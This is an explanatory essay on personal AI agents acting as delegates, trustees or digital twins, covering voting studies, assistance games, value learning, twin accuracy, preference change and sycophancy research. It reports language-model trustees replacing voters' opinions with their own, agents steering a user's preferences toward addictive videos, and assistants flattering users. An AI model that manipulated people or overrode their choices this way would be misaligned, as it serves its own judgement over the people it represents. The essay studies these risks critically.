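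The trained models' task was also easy in some respects, because they were given each participant's real opinion on the question. No participant judged the new statements, and Jarrett and colleagues accept that human endorsement is the strongest test of a representative. They intend their agents for simulating discussions, for instance to improve a procedure before real people use it, and do not advocate replacing people with them when decisions matter.

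The standard is what people would actually do, including their mistakes, so an agent can't improve on it, and even a perfect match wouldn't be evidence in favour of a trustee. If the electrician's agent found an argument that won him the buses without the tax, he would get a higher payoff than if he had taken part himself, but the difference would count against the agent.

### Language models as trustees

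If an agent uses judgement instead of simply obeying, we have to ask whose judgement it is. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters, then asked four models (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku) to vote on proposals on their behalf. In the delegate version, the model predicted how the person would vote. In the trustee version, it scored from 0 to 100 how good it would be for the person if the proposal passed and if it failed, and a formula turned the two scores into a vote.

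Some prompts asked for a score for each of the next six five-year periods. The total for each option was

U = u₀ + αu₁ + α²u₂ + … + α⁵u₅,

where u₀ is the score for the first five years, u₁ the score for the next five, and so on. The weight α lies between 0 and 1, and if it is close to 1, the distant future counts almost as much as the present. Other prompts asked for only a short-term and a long-term score, combined as U = αu_short + (1 − α)u_long, so in this formula a low α favours the long term.

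One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican who looks after her elderly parents. Claude scored universal healthcare for her at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and scored not having it at 75 and 50. The trustee version therefore votes yes when the long term gets more than half the weight. The delegate version voted no, based on her politics.

Ten of the proposals were on topics without an expert consensus, including abortion, immigration and the minimum wage. The other five were on topics where experts largely agree: carbon emissions, vaccination, genetically modified food, fluoride in water and free trade. Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, with no voter described in the prompt, to see whether its votes for other people moved towards that opinion.

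On the contested proposals, the share of GPT-4o's votes that matched its own opinion rose from 63% in the delegate version to 83% in the trustee version with the most weight on the long term. For Claude Sonnet, it rose from 57% to 72%. Because the models' opinions leaned liberal, votes cast on behalf of Republicans changed most. Their agreement with the model's opinion rose from 19% to nearly 62%, while agreement for votes cast on behalf of Democrats fell from 92% to 86%. Average support for more immigration rose from 59% to 92%.

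On the five consensus proposals, three of the four models moved closer to expert opinion, and average support for restricting carbon emissions rose from 75% to nearly 100%. The study can't show whether this shift reflects good judgement or the models replacing voters' opinions with their own. The models' own opinions almost always agreed with the experts', so a trustee that only replaced the voter's opinion with the model's would also look wiser on these five proposals and more biased on the other ten.

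The results for GPT-4o mini, the exception, are a reason to doubt the scores. As a trustee, it voted for a proposal to raise tariffs on behalf of about 97% of the voters, and for a proposal to keep tariffs low on behalf of all of them. Fulay and colleagues suspect that the model wasn't capable enough for the task. Larger models gave steadier scores, but they also departed further from the delegate votes. On contested proposals, the gap was 20 percentage points for GPT-4o and 10 for GPT-4o mini.

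The voters were imaginary, so nobody could ask Maria which vote she thought had served her better. Developers have since replaced all four models, but better models wouldn't settle what counts as an interest. One of the prompts described a person's total benefit as money, relationships, happiness and career. A belief in self-reliance doesn't fit easily under any of these, so a trustee with such a prompt will tend to overrule people who vote on principle. The electrician's agent might be right about the taxis, or it might be voting as the model would have voted anyway.

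### Whether a copy would be an ally

Branwen's digital twin seems to avoid the choice between obeying people and overruling them. *Guardian Angels* defines personal identity as personality, values and preferences, and gives no special weight to memories or the body. Branwen argues that if a model captured all three, its principal could trust it as much as he trusts himself. It would be his ally "by definition", because it would have the same goals.

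A reply to *Guardian Angels* on the forum LessWrong disputes this. Many preferences refer to the person who has them, and a twin's copy of such a preference may refer to the twin instead. The electrician's wish for the buses to keep running survives copying, since he and his twin want the same buses to run. His wish to have money in his old age may not, because a twin with an exact copy of that wish could want the money for itself. Another commenter says he couldn't really blame his twin if it spent much of its time seducing the guardian angels of attractive women.

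The obvious fix is to make the twin want what the electrician wants for the electrician. This is probably possible, but the twin would no longer be a copy, and training it to predict his writing won't be enough, because he writes "I" throughout. The difference hardly matters for a twin that only drafts letters or predicts a vote. It could matter a great deal for one that runs for months with access to a bank account and has to decide whether to recommend its own replacement. A twin is therefore not loyal by definition, though this doesn't mean it would turn on its principal. A developer would have to build in loyalty and test for it, as with any other agent.

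The same commenter also objects to Branwen's wish for a twin that produces what its principal would produce, "but with higher quality". To build one, engineers would have to make a model of a person smarter, make it an ally of the original and be sure that its values had survived the change. The commenter thinks that engineers who could do this would already have solved most of AI alignment.

The strength of this objection depends on what "higher quality" means. Branwen's clearest example is about effort. A twin could carry out a laborious writing exercise that he had thought of but lacked the patience to finish, and he could read the result and reject it if it wasn't what he meant. He also expects the twin to ask him whenever it is unsure, and argues that learning to imitate one person with frequent check-ins is much easier than solving alignment in general. Mathematical guarantees for this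 kind of learning limit how much worse the learner does than its teacher.

Those guarantees cover an agent that stays close to what the person would do. They don't establish whether he would want a particular improvement, and he can only judge that if he understands it. The electrician could tell whether a letter to the council was a better version of his own, but he couldn't judge a forty-page pension contract that way. An agent that used better judgement than his on the contract would be acting as a trustee, even if it wrote in his voice and predicted that he would have done the same.

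The commenter would prefer an assistant with a single personality that researchers can concentrate on aligning and then configure for each person. Testing would be easier because a fault found once could be fixed for everyone. Branwen replies, in effect, that people will rightly suspect such a model of bringing in its own politics. Fulay and colleagues found a shift towards the models' own opinions, which gives him some support. A twin might avoid that bias if it imitated its principal accurately enough, but it would still have to deal with a principal who wants contradictory things.

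### A request for better odds

A further reply to *Guardian Angels* discusses what the agent should do for a woman addicted to online sports betting. Suppose she asks it late on a Friday night to find her better odds on a football match.

If a gambler asks her agent to find better odds, an agent acting as her delegate finds them. This could save her money at first. If bookmakers keep 5% of her stakes on average and the agent's comparisons reduce this to 3%, her expected loss on £1,000 of bets a week falls from £50 to £30. But if the better odds encourage her to bet £2,000 a week, her expected loss rises to £60. The delegate would be following her wishes more efficiently while her life got worse.

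When a woman who can't stop gambling asks for the odds on a bet, an assistant either gives them or refuses and suggests a helpline, depending on a policy its developer wrote for all users. Either way, it leaves the decision to bet to her, which protects her freedom but does little to help her stop.

A twin is worse in one respect, because it might place the bets itself. If it imitated her perfectly, it would chase her losses at two in the morning and fully satisfy the outcome definition. It would also reproduce her regret on Saturday about the whole evening. Both the betting and the regret come from her, so Branwen's rule that an agent may steer people only in directions that come from them doesn't settle which one the agent should follow.

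A trustee would probably refuse to place the bet, and might block her betting accounts. Fulay and colleagues' formula weighs short-term against long-term interests using a parameter, α. A bet could score high on excitement now and low on her finances later, so the answer would depend on α, and whoever set α would be deciding how she should live. That may be better than the alternatives for someone in serious debt, but it would be an insult to someone who enjoys staking £5 on a Saturday match.

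Forethought's *Angel-on-the-shoulder AI tools* describes a less intrusive option, a "guardian angel" system that warns people when they may be about to do something they could seriously regret, and helps them think through what they really want. The agent could tell her that she has lost £900 this month and ask whether she still wants the odds. That respects her judgement, but a warning may not overcome an addiction, and she may still tap yes.

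She could give the agent more authority in advance. On a Sunday morning she might tell it to make her wait 24 hours before any bet over £10, and to ignore her if she tries to cancel the rule at night. The agent would then act as a trustee on Friday because she had told it to, within limits she set and could change the next day. This is close to the balance Pitkin recommends. Her values may also change permanently, so the rule should be easy to end when she is calm.

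If she has never asked for such a rule, the agent has no earlier decision of hers to enforce. It can warn her, but it should probably then give her the odds. If an agent could lock an adult's accounts based on its own diagnosis, it could also lock the accounts of the man with his £5 bet.

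## How an agent learns one person's values

Delegates, trustees and digital twins all need information about their principal's values. A gambler can give an agent a rule about late-night bets, but nobody can write down in advance everything that matters to them. The agent has to infer the rest from what its principal says and does, and it needs a way to detect when it has too little information to act.

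### The assistance game

An assistance game is a model of a person and a machine that share one goal, which the person knows and the machine must infer. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gave the model its standard form. It builds on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers the goal that would explain a person's behaviour. If a robot adopted the goals it inferred as its own, then after watching people get coffee in the morning, it would try to get coffee for itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead want the robot to have one fixed aim, getting the person what the person wants, and to become better at it as it learns.

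The game has these elements:

- S is the set of states the world can be in, such as which loan offers are open.
- Aᴴ and Aᴿ are the actions available to the human and the robot.
- T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and both players' actions.
- Θ is the set of possible goals. The actual goal, θ, is one member of this set, and only the human observes it.
- R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ) is the reward, which is the same for both players.
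- P₀ gives the probability of each starting state and goal before play begins. Both players know it.
- γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

In each round, both players see the state, act, receive the same reward and observe each other's action. The robot then revises its estimate of θ. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the players can do as well as possible even if the robot tracks only the current state and a probability for each possible goal.

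Because both players receive the same reward, the human benefits from teaching the robot what she values. In one example, a woman makes two office supplies while a robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple 1 − θ. If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples, so making two staples would be worth 1.02 to her and making one of each would be worth 1.00. But if she made two staples, the robot would conclude that she strongly prefers them and make 90, worth 45.9. If she made one of each, it would make 50 of each, worth 50. She therefore makes one of each, giving up 0.02 on her own items to gain 4.1 on the robot's. A robot that assumed she was only maximizing the value of her own two items would misread her preferences.

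Early experiments with the game used about ten possible goals or fewer, while *AssistanceZero* (2025) works with roughly 10⁴⁰⁰. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) studies repeated play and shows that fast learning algorithms can guarantee about 63% of the reward that the best pair of strategies would have earned. No fast algorithm can guarantee more unless a widely believed conjecture in computer science is false. This limit applies to the worst case, and ordinary tasks may be easier. The model also assumes that the person knows θ and that θ never changes, which is a bigger difficulty for personal agents.

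### When to ask

A machine that was certain of the goal would have no reason to ask about it, since no answer could change what it did. Uncertainty gives it a reason. Suppose an agent is about to accept a loan offer for the fruit picker. Accepting is worth +10 to her if the agent has read her rightly and −20 if it hasn't. Asking costs 1 for the interruption, and if she says no, the agent declines the offer, which is worth 0. If p is the probability that the agent has read her rightly, the expected values are:

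Acting without asking: 10p − 20(1 − p) = 30p − 20

Asking first: 10p − 1

The agent should ask her when p, its confidence that the offer would suit her, is between 10% and 95%. At 90%, asking is worth 8 and acting is worth 7, but at 99%, asking is worth 8.9 and acting is worth 9.7. Below 10%, the agent should decline without asking because the offer is so unlikely to suit her.

More generally, the agent should ask before acting if the chance of a mistake multiplied by its cost is greater than the cost of asking. If a bad loan would cost her 200 instead of 20, the agent should ask unless it is at least 99.5% sure. This rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. An agent that is 97% confident but right only 80% of the time will act on the original offer and earn 4 on average, when asking would have earned 7.

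The number of decisions also limits how often an agent can consult its principal. An agent that makes 1,000 decisions a day and asks about 1% of them asks ten questions. At a million decisions a day, the same rate produces 10,000 questions, which would take almost 28 hours to answer at ten seconds each. *Guardian Angels* aims for "a few hard, informative questions per day" and expects frequent check-ins to make an agent more than 99% autonomous. That would be enough at 1,000 decisions a day, but at a million, keeping to ten questions would require the agent to handle 99.999% of decisions alone.

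Most of a million decisions would be trivial, so the agent could reasonably skip asking about them. It could also ask about rules instead of individual cases. If the fruit picker says never to share her medical records with a lender, that one answer settles thousands of decisions. But foreseeing everything a rule will affect is harder than judging one loan, so a bad rule may do more damage than a bad answer about a single case. When an automated decision loop finishes in seconds, the agent has to ask before the loop starts, so rules may be all she can give.

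### Written constitutions and interviews

A personal constitution is the simplest way to give an agent this information. The principal writes down what matters to them, which goals take priority when they conflict, and what the agent must never do. The agent reads this document before each task. Writing it takes perhaps an hour or two and requires a good deal of self-knowledge. A major advantage is that the principal can read the document and correct any mistakes.

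The usual problem is that people state their goals badly. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of King Midas, who wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. Even a sensible instruction such as "avoid debt" leaves it unclear whether a fruit picker should borrow £300 to repair the car that gets her to work.

A short document can be about as useful as a much longer record. *Structuring Survey Histories for LLM Digital Twins* (Ye, Deng and Candogan, 2026) used Twin-2K-500, a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans who each answered 500 questions. For 100 of these people, a language model turned the survey answers into a profile with sections on the person's background, values and way of making decisions. Two small models from 2026 then predicted answers that the profile-writing model had not seen. They were 1.27 and 1.19 percentage points more accurate with the profile than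 with the full survey transcript.

Most of the gain came from the section on values, which covered budgets, attitudes to risk, how much the person would pay for things and similar matters. The section on decision-making did not significantly improve overall accuracy. The gain was small and depended heavily on questions about prices. If all 17 tasks count equally, the gain remains statistically significant for only one of the two models. A model wrote the profiles, so the result doesn't show how well people would describe themselves.

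Interviews can bring out things that people wouldn't think to write down. An interviewer, human or AI, asks about the principal's life and opinions and follows up on the answers. The system stores the transcript along with notes from later conversations. Before each task, it adds the whole record, or passages selected by a search, to the model's prompt without changing the model itself.

This method needs hours of the principal's time and a safe place to keep a very intimate record. It can fail because a lifetime of messages and documents won't fit in a prompt, and a search may miss a passage that is relevant for an unexpected reason. A system that shortens a long conversation may also drop an instruction. Branwen mentions an agent that could delete someone's emails because the shortened version left out the order to keep them.

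Giving a model more of a person's writing doesn't always help it represent them. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four language models people's Facebook posts and had them complete a 60-question personality test as those people. The posts didn't consistently make the answers more accurate, and adding more posts didn't steadily reduce the error. The models did best for people near the middle of each personality scale and were unreliable for people at the ends. The four models included GPT-4 and Llama 3.1, so current models might do better. Still, the posts people write for their friends may contain little of what an agent needs to know.

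### Learning from choices

An agent can also learn from what its principal chooses. A reward model gives every option a score, and a personal reward model adds a component for the individual:

rᵢ(x) = r₀(x) + wᵢ · φ(x)

Here r₀(x) is the score that option x gets from people in general, φ(x) is a list of the option's features, such as the size and interest rate of a loan, and wᵢ shows how much more or less person i cares about each feature than other people do. The probability that this person chooses option a over option b is

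P(a over b) = exp(βrᵢ(a)) / [exp(βrᵢ(a)) + exp(βrᵢ(b))].

The number β measures how reliably people choose the option they value more. If β is zero, they choose at random, and if it is very large, they almost never choose the option they value less.

Developers first estimate r₀ from many people's choices. A new user then compares some pairs of options, and an algorithm adjusts wᵢ to make that user's choices as probable as possible. For example, suppose β is 1 and people in general score a larger, cheaper loan one point above a smaller one. The predicted chance that the fruit picker chooses the larger loan is then 73%. After she has turned down several large loans, the algorithm might estimate that her dislike of debt takes three points off the larger loan. The smaller loan then leads by two points, and the predicted chance that she chooses the larger one falls to 12%.

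If the model has few comparisons from a person, it will treat her much like everyone else, which is worst for people with unusual values. It can also infer the wrong values if its list of features is incomplete. If she refuses a loan because the bank once evicted her brother, and the list contains only loan sizes and rates, the model will attribute her refusal to the rate.

The value of β matters too. In an experiment with a simulated robot, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how accurately the robot expected its teacher to choose, and it did best when it expected some mistakes. It learned nothing from what it saw if it expected random behaviour. If it expected perfect behaviour, it couldn't distinguish between the many goals that predicted the same actions.

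### Training on the person's own data

Branwen thinks that a prompt mostly helps a model find patterns it has already learned, so an agent for an unusual person needs changes to the model itself. He proposes dynamic evaluation, which means continuing to train a language model on new text while it is in use. The model goes through an email its principal has written, predicting each word and then adjusting its internal settings to make the real word slightly more likely. If the principal corrects a draft, the correction becomes training data too.

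The method needs a lot of the person's writing. Branwen's prototype uses about a gigabyte of text, including more than a million of his own chat messages, and he hopes to make it work later for people with little or no archive. The method also takes more than three times as much computing as ordinary use, because each prediction is followed by an adjustment that takes about twice as much computing.

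A model that trains on new material can lose old skills, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. According to Branwen, mixing in a small amount of general text largely prevents this and may add as little as 5% to the cost. Getting the model to use what it has learned is harder. It may memorise a statement in one form and fail to recall it when asked about the subject in a different way, and it may mishandle negative statements. An agent trained on the fruit picker's remark that she would never borrow from a certain bank might still include that bank when it compares lenders. Branwen suggests rewriting each item in several ways and turning it into questions and answers before training.

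Predicting someone's words is also an imperfect way to learn what they want. A tenant whose emails to her landlord are always polite may be furious about the damp. Branwen was still exploring his prototype in summer 2026 and gives no test results, so the case for using dynamic evaluation in personal agents depends on how well it has worked in other uses of language models.

### Choosing the questions

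An agent that can ask only ten questions a day should choose them carefully. Branwen suggests using an ensemble, a group of models trained on the same person in slightly different ways. Each model predicts the principal's answer to every question the agent might ask. If all five models predict that the electrician would refuse a new credit card, his answer would probably add no information. If three predict that he would pay extra for a morning hospital appointment and two predict that he wouldn't, the question is worth asking. The agent then trains the models on his answer and occasionally replaces the least accurate one.

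An agent can learn as much from one well-chosen question as from many random ones. If the most a person would pay for a taxi home is between nothing and £64, the agent can ask whether he would pay £32, then £16 or £48 depending on the answer, and find the limit to within a pound in six questions. Branwen conjectures that the main differences between people's personalities and moral values amount to perhaps a few kilobits of information. A yes-or-no answer provides at most one bit, so at ten questions a day the first thousand bits would take at least 100 days. A thousand bits might be enough to describe a person in outline, but probably not to capture details such as which neighbour he would lend his car to.

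Models built on the same base can all make the same mistake, in which case they would agree and the agent would never ask the question that could have exposed it. Models can also disagree about unimportant things, such as pizza toppings, so the agent needs to weigh disagreement by how serious a mistake would be, as in the loan example. Branwen estimates that an ensemble of three models under dynamic evaluation would cost more than six times as much as one ordinary model, although he expects smaller models to offset some of that.

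### How accurate digital twins are

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known attempt to simulate particular people. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The researchers then tested whether a language model given a person's transcript could predict that person's answers to the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of attitudes. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the often-quoted result, 85%, is a relative figure. People don't always give the same answer twice, so the researchers divided the model's accuracy by how accurately participants repeated their own answers two weeks later. Simulations given only demographic details, such as age and sex, reached about 70% on this scale.

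Park and colleagues have since revised the paper and now use Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The table gives the new results for 150 survey questions. The last column shows each score divided by the participants' own consistency.

| Basis of the prediction | Correct answers | Relative to own consistency |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.0% | 44% |
| The most common answer | 59.3% | 75% |
| A paragraph the person wrote | 59.7% | 75% |
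| Demographic details | 60.4% | 76% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 87% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 87% |
| Interview and survey | 72.8% | 92% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% | 100% |

The 92% score is less impressive than it sounds, because always giving the most common answer, with no knowledge of the person, scores 75% on the same relative scale. Interviews and surveys together still close about two-thirds of the gap between that baseline and people's own consistency. The paragraphs people wrote about themselves hardly helped. This is discouraging for short personal constitutions, although Park and colleagues had asked people to describe their background and personality, not to write instructions for an agent.

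Behaviour was harder to predict than attitudes. Participants also played five economic games for real money, including one in which a player decides how to share a sum with someone else. The average error in predicting their choices was 0.29 with interviews and surveys and 0.27 with demographic details alone, compared with 0.21 when participants repeated the games. Two hours of conversation and a long survey therefore didn't help predict what people did with money, which many personal agents would need to predict.

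Digital twins have done worse on unfamiliar subjects. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited people from the Twin-2K-500 dataset to take part in 19 new studies, on subjects from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. Each person's twin was the language model GPT-4.1, prompted with that person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions. A twin scored 1 if it matched its human's answer exactly, and 0.833 if it answered 6 when the human answered 5 on a seven-point scale.

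The twins' average accuracy was 0.748. The same model scored 0.746 with only 14 demographic facts and 0.734 with no personal information, while random answers scored 0.629. Hundreds of extra answers about each person therefore added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help capture differences between people, raising the average correlation between twins and their humans from 0.15 with demographic facts alone to 0.20, but both figures are low. Peng and colleagues also tried other settings and other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, but the best correlation they reached was 0.23.

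Twins also gave less varied answers than people on 154 of the 164 measures, and they were more accurate for people who were richer, better educated or politically moderate. They were more willing than the people they represented to accept hiring by algorithm. That bias would be a problem in an agent that represents a job applicant to a hiring algorithm.

It isn't clear why Park and colleagues got better results. They used a newer model and scored it differently, so the numbers aren't directly comparable. Their questions were also mostly about politics, religion, family and institutions, where one opinion is often a good guide to another. A person's religion may be a poor guide to which handbag she would buy. Neither study let a twin take someone's place in a real negotiation or vote, so neither shows that a twin would have reached the same outcome as the person.

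### Groups and individuals

A simulation can be accurate about a group and poor at predicting its members. If 60 of 100 people support a tax, a program that assigns "yes" to 60 of them at random will get the total right, but its answers for individual people will be right only 52% of the time on average.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system built without interviews or individual training records. On average, only about 6% of its simulated answers to opinion surveys would have had to change for the totals to match the real ones exactly. That could be very useful to a pollster, but mistakes about different people can cancel out in the totals, which doesn't help a person whose agent is wrong about her.

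*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) argues that a simulated person is worth using only if it predicts people's answers better than a simpler method, such as looking up what people of the same age and background usually answer. Peng and colleagues ran the same kind of check with the demographic versions of their twins.

### What people think of an AI's account of them

People can also judge whether an AI has understood them. *AI and My Values* (Yun, Su and Wang, January 2026) reports an experiment with 20 people in their twenties, recruited through personal and professional networks. The participants chatted with a friendly bot for about a month, sending an average of 159 messages each. The bot's instructions didn't mention values. Afterwards, a language model used the chats to predict each participant's answers to a 57-question survey of personal values, which the participants also completed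 themselves.

Averaged across the 19 values in the survey, the model matched the person's answer exactly 30% of the time and came within one point on the six-point scale 64% of the time. Two people choosing at random would match 17% of the time and come within one point 44% of the time. When participants compared charts of the two sets of answers without knowing which was which, 15 preferred the chart from their own survey and five preferred the model's. One of the five realised that she had misread some of the questions, so participants' own answers were not a perfect standard.

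The participants were more impressed when the model answered questions in their voice. They rated how much the answers were like them, giving 4.8 or more out of 6 to answers based on their chats and 3.7 or less to answers based on random values. By the end, 13 of the 20 were convinced that AI can understand human values.

The model sometimes gave a value a low score because it hadn't come up in a person's chats. One man had rated the security of his country 5 out of 6 in the survey but never discussed it in his chats. The model gave it 2, with the explanation that he didn't really think about it, and he then decided the model was right. Yun and colleagues regard this as automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's judgement over one's own. This is a serious problem for any agent that checks its picture of a person by asking for approval. If the agent's explanation changes the person's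 mind, their approval isn't evidence that the picture was correct.

### Whether choices reveal values

An agent that perfectly predicts what people choose might still not know what they value. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that the same behaviour is usually consistent with many different goals. If the fruit picker takes a loan at 30% interest, she may not mind debt, she may not have understood the rate, or she may have had no other way to repair her car. An agent that assumes people choose well will conclude that the loan suited her. If it assumes instead that people often make mistakes, it could attribute almost any values to her and explain the loan as an error. The agent can't work out which assumption is right by observing more loans like this one.

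The usual reply is that agents can learn from more than a record of choices. The fruit picker can explain why she took the loan, the agent can see what she does when a cheaper one is available, and she can correct it when it draws the wrong conclusion. The assistance game allows for this kind of teaching. Results from Park and colleagues also give the reply some support, since interviews and surveys together predicted attitudes better than either did alone.

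One participant in the values experiment shows why an agent needs to know both what a person says and what they do. She rated caring for nature 5 out of 6, while the model gave it 2. When she saw the difference, she said she did care a lot but wasn't doing much about it. An agent that knew only her actions would have missed that she valued nature. If it had only her survey answers, it might have started donating her money to conservation charities.

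Richer evidence helps most when the explanation is a fact the agent can find out, such as whether the person understood the interest rate. It helps less when the evidence conflicts, as with the gambler who regrets her bets. Her agent could predict both the bets and the regret perfectly and still not know which should guide it. She is the best person to settle that, so it would be worth using one of the day's ten questions to ask her, preferably when she is calm.

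## Keeping up with a person whose values change

The assistance game treats a person's goal as fixed, but a personal agent might serve someone for forty years. If it never updated its model of her values, it would end up acting on ones she no longer held. But accepting every change without question could lead it to act on wishes that it had caused her to have.

### Four explanations for one request

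Suppose the fruit picker, who has always hated debt, asks her agent to find her a £2,000 loan. At least four things could explain this:

- She has new information. She used to think every loan cost 30% a year, and a friend has just got one at 6%. Her values are the same, so the agent should check the rate, correct anything else she has misunderstood, and leave its picture of her values alone.
- Her circumstances have changed. Her car has broken down for good and she can't get to work without one. She hates debt as much as ever, so the agent should find the loan, help her pay it off early and then go back to avoiding debt.
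- She cares about different things. She wants to start a business and minds owing money less than she did. The agent should confirm this with her and then look at other loans differently too.
- The agent changed her. For months it has been showing her stories about people who borrowed and did well, because she used to thank it for them. It should stop, tell her what it did, and not rely on her new attitude unless it turns out to be an endorsed change, one she would accept on reflection, knowing how it came about.

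The agent can rule out some of these explanations by asking her a question. If she would want the loan even with a working car, the breakdown doesn't explain why she wants it. The agent's own influence is much harder to detect, because the agent would have to know what she would want now if it had behaved differently. A record of everything it showed her would at least let her, or someone she trusts, look for a pattern.

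### The hiker and the short videos

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces the fixed goal with one that can change. In the assistance game, an action affects only the state of the world. In this model, an action can also affect how the person judges things, written θ. T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a, taken when the state is s and the person's way of judging is θ, leads to s′ and θ′. Because θ covers beliefs and moods as well as values, the model does not distinguish informing someone from manipulating them. The model also assumes that the agent knows θ and how it will change, so better methods of learning people's values would not remove the difficulty.

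The difficulty is to decide whose judgement counts. If xₜ is what happens in week t, the agent could try to maximise any of these totals:

U_initial = Σ R(xₜ; θ₀)

U_current = Σ R(xₜ; θₜ)

U_final = Σ R(xₜ; θ_H)

The first scores every week by the preferences the person started with, the second by the preferences they hold at the start of that week, and the third by the preferences they end up with.

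Take a man who wants to spend his Saturdays hiking. With his agent's help he can have Saturdays that he would score 6 out of 10. The agent could instead get him hooked on short videos, and after one Saturday of them he would want nothing else and score his Saturdays 9. Suppose that his two possible selves would score each kind of Saturday like this:

| | Agent helps him hike | Agent shows him videos | No agent |
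|---|---|---|---|
| The man who wants to hike | 6 | 1 | 4 |
| The man who wants videos | 2 | 9 | 3 |

Over ten Saturdays, the agent's two policies get these totals:

| Standard | Hiking | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| Initial preferences | 60 | 10 |
| Current preferences | 60 | 82 |
| Final preferences | 60 | 90 |
| Endorsed preferences, if he would reject the change | 60 | 10 |
| Endorsed preferences, if he would accept it | 60 | 82 |

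The current standard gives videos a total of 82, because he still wants to hike on the first Saturday and scores videos 1, then scores them 9 on each of the other nine. Their running total passes hiking's on the third Saturday, by 19 to 18. Carroll and colleagues study a simplified case in which a person can switch from one set of preferences to another but not back. They prove that an agent that maximises current satisfaction and plans far enough ahead will cause the switch if the switch makes a higher long-run average satisfaction possible. They think that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time come close to this standard.

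An agent that planned only one Saturday ahead would take him hiking. But short-term planning encourages clickbait, because the agent considers the attention clickbait gets today and ignores the user's later loss of trust.

The final standard, which judges by the man's values after they change, is worse because it ignores the objections he would have had before. Ordinary training from human feedback is similar in that raters judge an answer after reading it, so a model can learn to win them over with flattery.

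Using his initial preferences as the standard gives the answer most people would want here, but only because he started out as a hiker. If he had started out hooked on videos and then took an interest in hiking, an agent following the same standard would steer him back to videos. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Asking him again every year what he wants might not help, because by then he would say he wanted more videos.

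Endorsed preferences seem to avoid these faults, but someone has to decide what counts as reflection and which self does the reflecting. He would have rejected the change when he was a hiker, but he might be glad of it now that he watches videos. We can't settle this from the tables, because every figure could stay the same if the agent had led him to the cello instead of short videos, and many people would think that change had done him good. Even comparing a 9 with a 6 assumes that a point means as much to him after the change as before it.

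### Evidence from real assistants

Several recent experiments have tested whether assistants flatter their users and whether people change after using them. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025), Jain, Park and colleagues had 38 American students use a chatbot for two weeks, averaging 90 queries each. They then asked five language models for advice on personal dilemmas, with and without information about each student, and used another model to judge whether the replies were too agreeable. A memory profile (a short summary of the user) raised agreeableness by 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 33% for Claude Sonnet 4 and 16% for GPT 4.1 Mini. It made no significant difference for Llama 4 Scout or for GPT 5.1, the newest of the five, so memory does not always increase flattery. *Recalling Too Well* (2026) tested three popular memory systems and also found that they may increase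 flattery.

When Jain and colleagues asked two of the models to explain political topics, the explanations moved towards a student's own views only if the model could infer those views. A personal agent is supposed to know its principal far better than a chatbot does after two weeks, so it would have more opportunity to tell her what she already thinks.

Flattery from an AI can also change how people feel about each other. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to four groups. For three weeks, three of the groups discussed personal matters with an AI, which affirmed the views of one group, challenged those of another and stayed neutral with the third. The fourth group used no AI. People usually prefer to take personal problems to friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points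 weaker on a seven-point scale in the group with the flattering AI than in the neutral group. People with the flattering AI were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives (5.51 against 5.70), though they spent as much time with other people. The effects were small, and the researchers had instructed the model to flatter.

Even a short conversation can affect whom people want to talk to next. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked people whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with an AI or a human stranger, then randomly assigned them to talk to one or the other for five minutes. Afterwards, 70.1% of those who had talked to the AI chose an AI for their next conversation, compared with 45.5% of those who had talked to a person. The shift also occurred among people who had first preferred a human. In a 28-day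 trial with 981 people, run with OpenAI, daily conversations moved preferences towards AI and away from humans, but only when the conversations were personal.

That trial may have changed little else. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes another report, apparently on the same trial, that found the assigned conditions had no significant effect on the outcomes it measured. People who used the chatbot more did worse, but they chose how much to use it, so their problems may have led them to use it more.

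Personalising a chatbot seems to make little difference to how quickly people warm to it. In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people asked a chatbot for relationship advice on five consecutive days. One version had access to earlier conversations, another had a profile drawn from a survey, and a third had neither. People felt closer to all three over time and rated them as more competent, at about the same rate. But their sharing of personal details increased faster with the version that had access to earlier conversations. Everyone used a chatbot, so the trial can't show how people would have changed without one.

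The best evidence against the worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann's *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026). They gave 1,500 people a selection from 30 decision tasks, such as investing money or sharing it with a stranger, and recorded which way each person was leaning before some of them consulted an AI. The AI was 29 percentage points more likely to mention an argument if it supported the person's leaning. Even so, people who consulted it moved away from their first leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average. In a survey of 249 researchers, 82.3% had predicted the opposite. The effect was weaker when the AI was instructed to flatter more, but people who consulted that version still didn't move further towards their leanings than people who consulted no AI.

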